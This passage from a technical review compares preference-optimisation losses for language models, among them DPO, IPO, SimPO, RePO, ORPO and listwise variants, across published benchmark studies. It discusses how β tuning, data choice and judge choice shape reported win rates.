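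Their correction mixes the loss on the observed ranking with a small share of the loss on the worst possible ranking. The worst ranking is easy to find because it lists the responses from the lowest current score to the highest. In a second experiment, the policy generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the correction, going from two responses to four lowered the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's from 7.8% to 5.9% for the small model and from 25.0% to 23.8% for the large one. With the best correction for each model, four responses gave 10.5% and 28.9%, and two gave 10.2% and 27.7%.

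Haldar and colleagues likewise found only a small advantage for Plackett-Luce over DPO after equal numbers of training steps. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation with the target order was 0.113 for Plackett-Luce and 0.100 for DPO. Their own method reached 0.165, but it isn't purely a ranking loss. It rewards high relative scores for responses near the top of the order and penalises high relative scores for those near the bottom, so shifting every score by the same amount changes the loss. Even with this method, the model ordered only 56.7% of pairs correctly, up from 51.6% before training.

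Lee and colleagues report much larger gains from a list containing information missing from the usual pairs. They rank four responses to a non-English prompt: a good answer in the prompt's language, a good one in English, a poor one in the prompt's language and a poor one in English. With three models and five languages, their method beat supervised training plus DPO on length-controlled win rate in all 15 cases. For Llama-3-8B in Swahili, the rates were 61.8% and 46.2%. The DPO baseline never compared answers across languages, so the experiment shows the value of those comparisons more clearly than the value of the list weights. The gains also persisted under other weighting schemes.

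### A search metric for a model that gives one answer

DCG's discount suits someone who reads down a page of results and pays less attention to each successive one. A chatbot user usually sees a single response, and NDCG, like ranking accuracy, doesn't measure how much probability the best response receives. Suppose responses A, B and C have grades of 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 has a perfect NDCG of 1 but an average grade of 0.52. A policy that gives them 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 has a lower NDCG, 0.96, but an average grade of 0.92. NDCG also puts much of its weight on positions that matter little to the user. In a list of eight, first place has only a quarter of the total discount weight.

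The best reply is that the metric is only a way to use the grades. A pair records that A beat B, but not whether B was nearly as good or useless. Models got worse as the loss approached true NDCG, which fits this reply because it suggests that the metric is more useful as a guide to weighting than as a target. Zhao and colleagues also found that using the grade ψ as the gain, instead of 2^ψ − 1, made little difference.

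This reply justifies using grades but not the discount for position, since a pairwise loss could weight each pair by the difference in gain alone. Liu and colleagues tested that weighting, and it did worse than the full swap weight on both summaries and dialogue. Their result is direct evidence that discounting by position also helps, although a reward model, not people, graded the lists.

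## How much the choice of loss matters in practice

Papers that propose a new preference loss usually report that it beats DPO. The starting model, data and settings differ from paper to paper, so the gain could come from any of these rather than the new loss. Several studies have compared many methods under the same conditions. In most of them, well-tuned losses on score differences finish within a few points of each other, but the best one varies from study to study.

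### Eight methods under one protocol

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran the most thoroughly tuned comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They put eight methods through the same two stages, supervised training and then preference training on a fixed set of pairs. For most methods they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates, then compared the methods at their best settings.

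Two of the eight, ORPO and ASFT, score a response by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its average probability per token. Their published versions have no β and combine both stages in one loss, so comparing them with DPO would test the training schedule as well as the loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part into a separate stage, ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Adding a β and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts by 43.4 points.

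The table gives Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after training on UltraFeedback. The model scored 2.6% before preference training. The intervals extend at most two points either side. Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, while pointwise losses treat each response separately.

| Pairwise | Win rate | Pointwise | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
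| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | ASFT | 13.5% |

DPO and IPO, which differ only in the curve, tie. The tuned values of β, 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, help explain why. IPO's value puts its target at a log-ratio difference of 500. When a pair's difference reaches 100, its gradient weight is still 85% of the initial weight under DPO and 80% under IPO. Over that range both losses are nearly straight lines, so their shapes can't make much difference. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight would be almost zero by that point, and IPO would be pushing the difference strongly back towards its target.

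Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. SimPO may be an exception. It had the highest Arena-Hard score for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although it was tried with only one learning rate on Llama.

### Pairwise and pointwise training

APO-Zero is a simple example of a pointwise method. Writing r for log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), its loss is

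−σ(β·r_w) + σ(β·r_l).

How strongly APO-Zero raises the preferred response's probability depends only on that probability. In the running example, a policy that gives the two responses log-probabilities of −58 and −52 has the same DPO loss, 0.51, as one that gives them −65 and −59. At β = 0.1, the APO-Zero loss is −0.100 for the first policy and −0.088 for the second, so it favours the policy that made the preferred response more likely.

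The cleanest comparison in the table is between ORPO (20.9%) and ASFT (13.5%). Both apply a logistic loss to the log-odds score, but ORPO applies it to the difference between the two responses' scores and ASFT applies it to each response's score separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise losses from two other scores, and the pairwise loss did better both times. Changing the score had no consistent effect, so they conclude that whether a loss is pairwise matters more than which score it uses.

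The advantage of pairwise methods depends on the task. With a 3B model on Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87%. On UltraFeedback, pairwise methods were clearly ahead with the 7B and 8B models, but not with the 3B model.

This result is some evidence against the argument that pairwise losses are worse because they do not constrain the overall level of the two probabilities. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this freedom is useful, because a pointwise loss also trains the model to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which takes capacity that a pairwise loss can use to correct misranked pairs. They expect this to matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, since the model has more capacity than it needs on easy tasks and too little to make the shift at all on hard ones. The explanation fits their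 results, but they devised it after seeing the pattern. Average win rates would also miss rare but serious harms from displacement, such as a model no longer refusing harmful requests.

### The case for the squared loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) argue in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that the shape of the loss curve does matter. They bound the KL divergence between the trained policy and a benchmark policy whose score differences minimise the expected loss on each pair separately. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, this benchmark is the optimum of the KL-penalised reward objective. The bound is looser when the trained policy's loss is further above its minimum, when the data cover the benchmark's responses less well, and when the loss has less curvature.

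Coverage matters because the loss controls errors only on responses in the dataset. The coverage constant limits how much larger the average squared error in the scores can be on the benchmark policy's responses than on the dataset. If the dataset contains few responses like the benchmark policy's, the constant is large and the bound is weak for any loss.

Curvature is the second derivative of Φ. It is 2 everywhere for the squared loss (1 − u)². For the logistic loss it is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which falls from 0.25 at a tie (u = 0) to 0.007 at u = 5. Moving a pair from u = 5 to u = 10 changes the logistic loss by less than 0.007, whereas moving a pair five units from the squared loss's target of u = 1 adds 25 to the squared loss. The logistic loss can therefore be very close to its minimum even when large errors in the scores put the policy far from the benchmark.

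We can't tell from the theorem alone which loss is better, because each loss has its own benchmark, and a result close to a poor benchmark may be no better than one further from a good benchmark. The squared loss recovers the true rewards only if preference probabilities are a linear function of the reward difference, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

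One experiment trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using each combination of two losses (logistic and squared) and two scores (with and without the reference model). Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the resulting summaries with the starting model's. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. Quality in the logistic runs peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss runs kept their gains. Dropping the reference model lowered quality slightly but consistently under the squared loss, and made little difference under the logistic loss before the collapse.

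By the end of training, the average difference in log-ratios was 73 under the logistic loss and below 5 under the squared loss. At the β of 0.1 used for the logistic runs, a difference of 73 implies that 99.9% of annotators would agree, which is implausible for summaries. The log-probabilities of both responses had also dropped sharply.

Only the loss and the score varied in this experiment, so the comparison is fair. However, Agarwal and colleagues tried only three values of β, and the logistic loss did best at the lowest, so its best value may be lower still. Stopping at 2,000 steps would also have avoided the collapse. The squared loss was clearly safer in long runs, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the best model trained with it is better.

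### A ReLU loss with one setting fewer

RePO, the hinge method described earlier, has no β, which leaves only the margin γ to tune. Wu and colleagues report these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, new labels | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.0% | 24.0% | 19.0% | 48.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
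| DPO | 40.2% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

For the second column, a different reward model ranked the responses.

RePO and SimPO differ only in the loss curve. RePO leads in all four columns, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. As Wu and colleagues raised SimPO's β from 1 to 10, its results approached RePO's, as expected if the ReLU is the limit of a steep logistic curve. RePO's more practical benefit may be that it is easier to tune, since RePO with γ fixed at 0.5 roughly matched SimPO.

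SLiC-HF also uses a hinge but trails RePO by 6 to 24 points. It scores whole responses instead of averaging over tokens and adds a supervised term, and one or both of these differences probably explain the gap. In this set of experiments, the choice of score and extra terms mattered much more than the shape of the loss curve.

### The same two losses in several studies

In the first broad comparison, in 2024, Tang and colleagues varied β and the length of training in a controlled setting. Performance rose and then fell as training went on. The losses gave similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference, but each needed its own β. On summarisation, too, the losses were about equally good once tuned, and β mattered more than the choice of loss.

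Two later studies cover more methods. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 methods for training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using more than 3,500 runs and an equal tuning budget for each method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO and 19 variants on Qwen 2.5 models trained on school mathematics problems. The table shows how DPO and IPO compare across the studies.

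| Study | Model | Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.3% | 22.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2 | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Reddit summaries | 62% | 66% |
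| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Anthropic dialogues | 67% | 48% |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 81.4% |

Neither loss is consistently better. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (October 2026) reports a similar result on a different task. In its preliminary tests on writing product reviews, IPO and three other variants didn't consistently beat DPO, and some were noticeably worse.

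Li found that none of the 19 variants was significantly better than DPO at 1.5B, but the test could detect only large effects. DPO's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five runs per method and a correction for 19 comparisons, a variant with the same spread would need to lead by about six points to count as significant. ORPO led by 4.1 points and IPO by 2.6. Li also reports that 12 of the methods had identical final losses in all five runs, even though their accuracies differed between runs, so it is unclear what this variation measures.

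### Why the verdicts differ

Tuning is probably the largest cause. On UltraFeedback, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best with β at 0.01 or below, while Li used 0.1 for both DPO and IPO. IPO regularises more strongly than DPO at the same β, so Li's comparison varies the strength of regularisation as well as the shape of the loss.

Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which sets a margin of 5 in log-probability per token, more than six times the largest that the SimPO paper recommends. SimPO came last at 1.5B parameters, 11.5 points behind DPO, and first at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but both results come from a setting far outside the recommended range. Mohri and Zhong's comparison of DPO, IPO and the cubic hinge also used one learning rate for all three. Even DPO scored much lower in Yang and colleagues' experiments than in other experiments on the same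 model.

β also affects how fast a model learns. At the start of training, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to δ − δ_ref is β/2 in size, whereas for IPO it is 1/β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes DPO's gradient ten times smaller and IPO's ten times larger. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, demonstrated the effect on DPO by training Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. If β only set the price of leaving the reference, the smallest β should have moved the policy furthest. Instead, the policy hardly moved at β = 0.0005. The final KL divergence peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and was only 0.54 at β = 0.01.

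Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below some threshold τ. For DPO this happens at

δ − δ_ref = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start and the pair never moves. The pair moves furthest when β is about 4.6τ. Most studies use Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients and so hides part of this effect, but Kruzhilov found that the effect reappears when β is very small. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the learning rate and β together, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did for most methods.

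The reliability of the labels may also affect which loss works better. IPO's squared loss stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a target, which helps if many labels are noise but may hurt if they are reliable. This is consistent with one result from Wu and colleagues, in which DPO's lead over IPO grew from 4.3 to 7.6 points when they used a better reward model to label the Llama data. However, the new labels may have changed more than the amount of noise, and none of these comparisons varied noise on its own.

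Some comparisons also mix fixed and fresh data. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, but don't say that they did the same for IPO. DPO's 19-point lead on the Anthropic dialogues may therefore come from fresher data. Gorbatovski and colleagues used fixed pairs throughout and warn that their conclusions may not hold for online training.

The choice of judge and the treatment of answer length can also change which loss scores higher. On summaries, IPO led DPO by four points over 200 prompts, but the lead disappeared when Spangher and colleagues replaced a 2B judge with a 7B one, under which both methods scored 69%. They estimate that their judge is right only 70% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B, the older method CPO beat RePO on Arena-Hard by 23.8% to 20.3%, but lost on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 26.2% to 30.4%.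 CPO's answers tended to be about 50% longer, and Arena-Hard doesn't penalise length.

### What developers vary instead

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, kept the loss fixed. It used DPO with each log-ratio divided by the length of the response, and tuned only the learning rate and the number of pairs. Performance rose to a peak that depended on the task, and further training made it worse. For a 500-token response, the paper's β of 5 is equivalent to 0.01 without the division by length, close to the values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best.

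The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared preference datasets with DPO held fixed, and a smaller mixture selected with the help of reward scores beat larger datasets. In Wu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, better labels raised DPO's win rate by 8.0 points, while switching from DPO to RePO on the original labels raised the win rate by 6.5 points.
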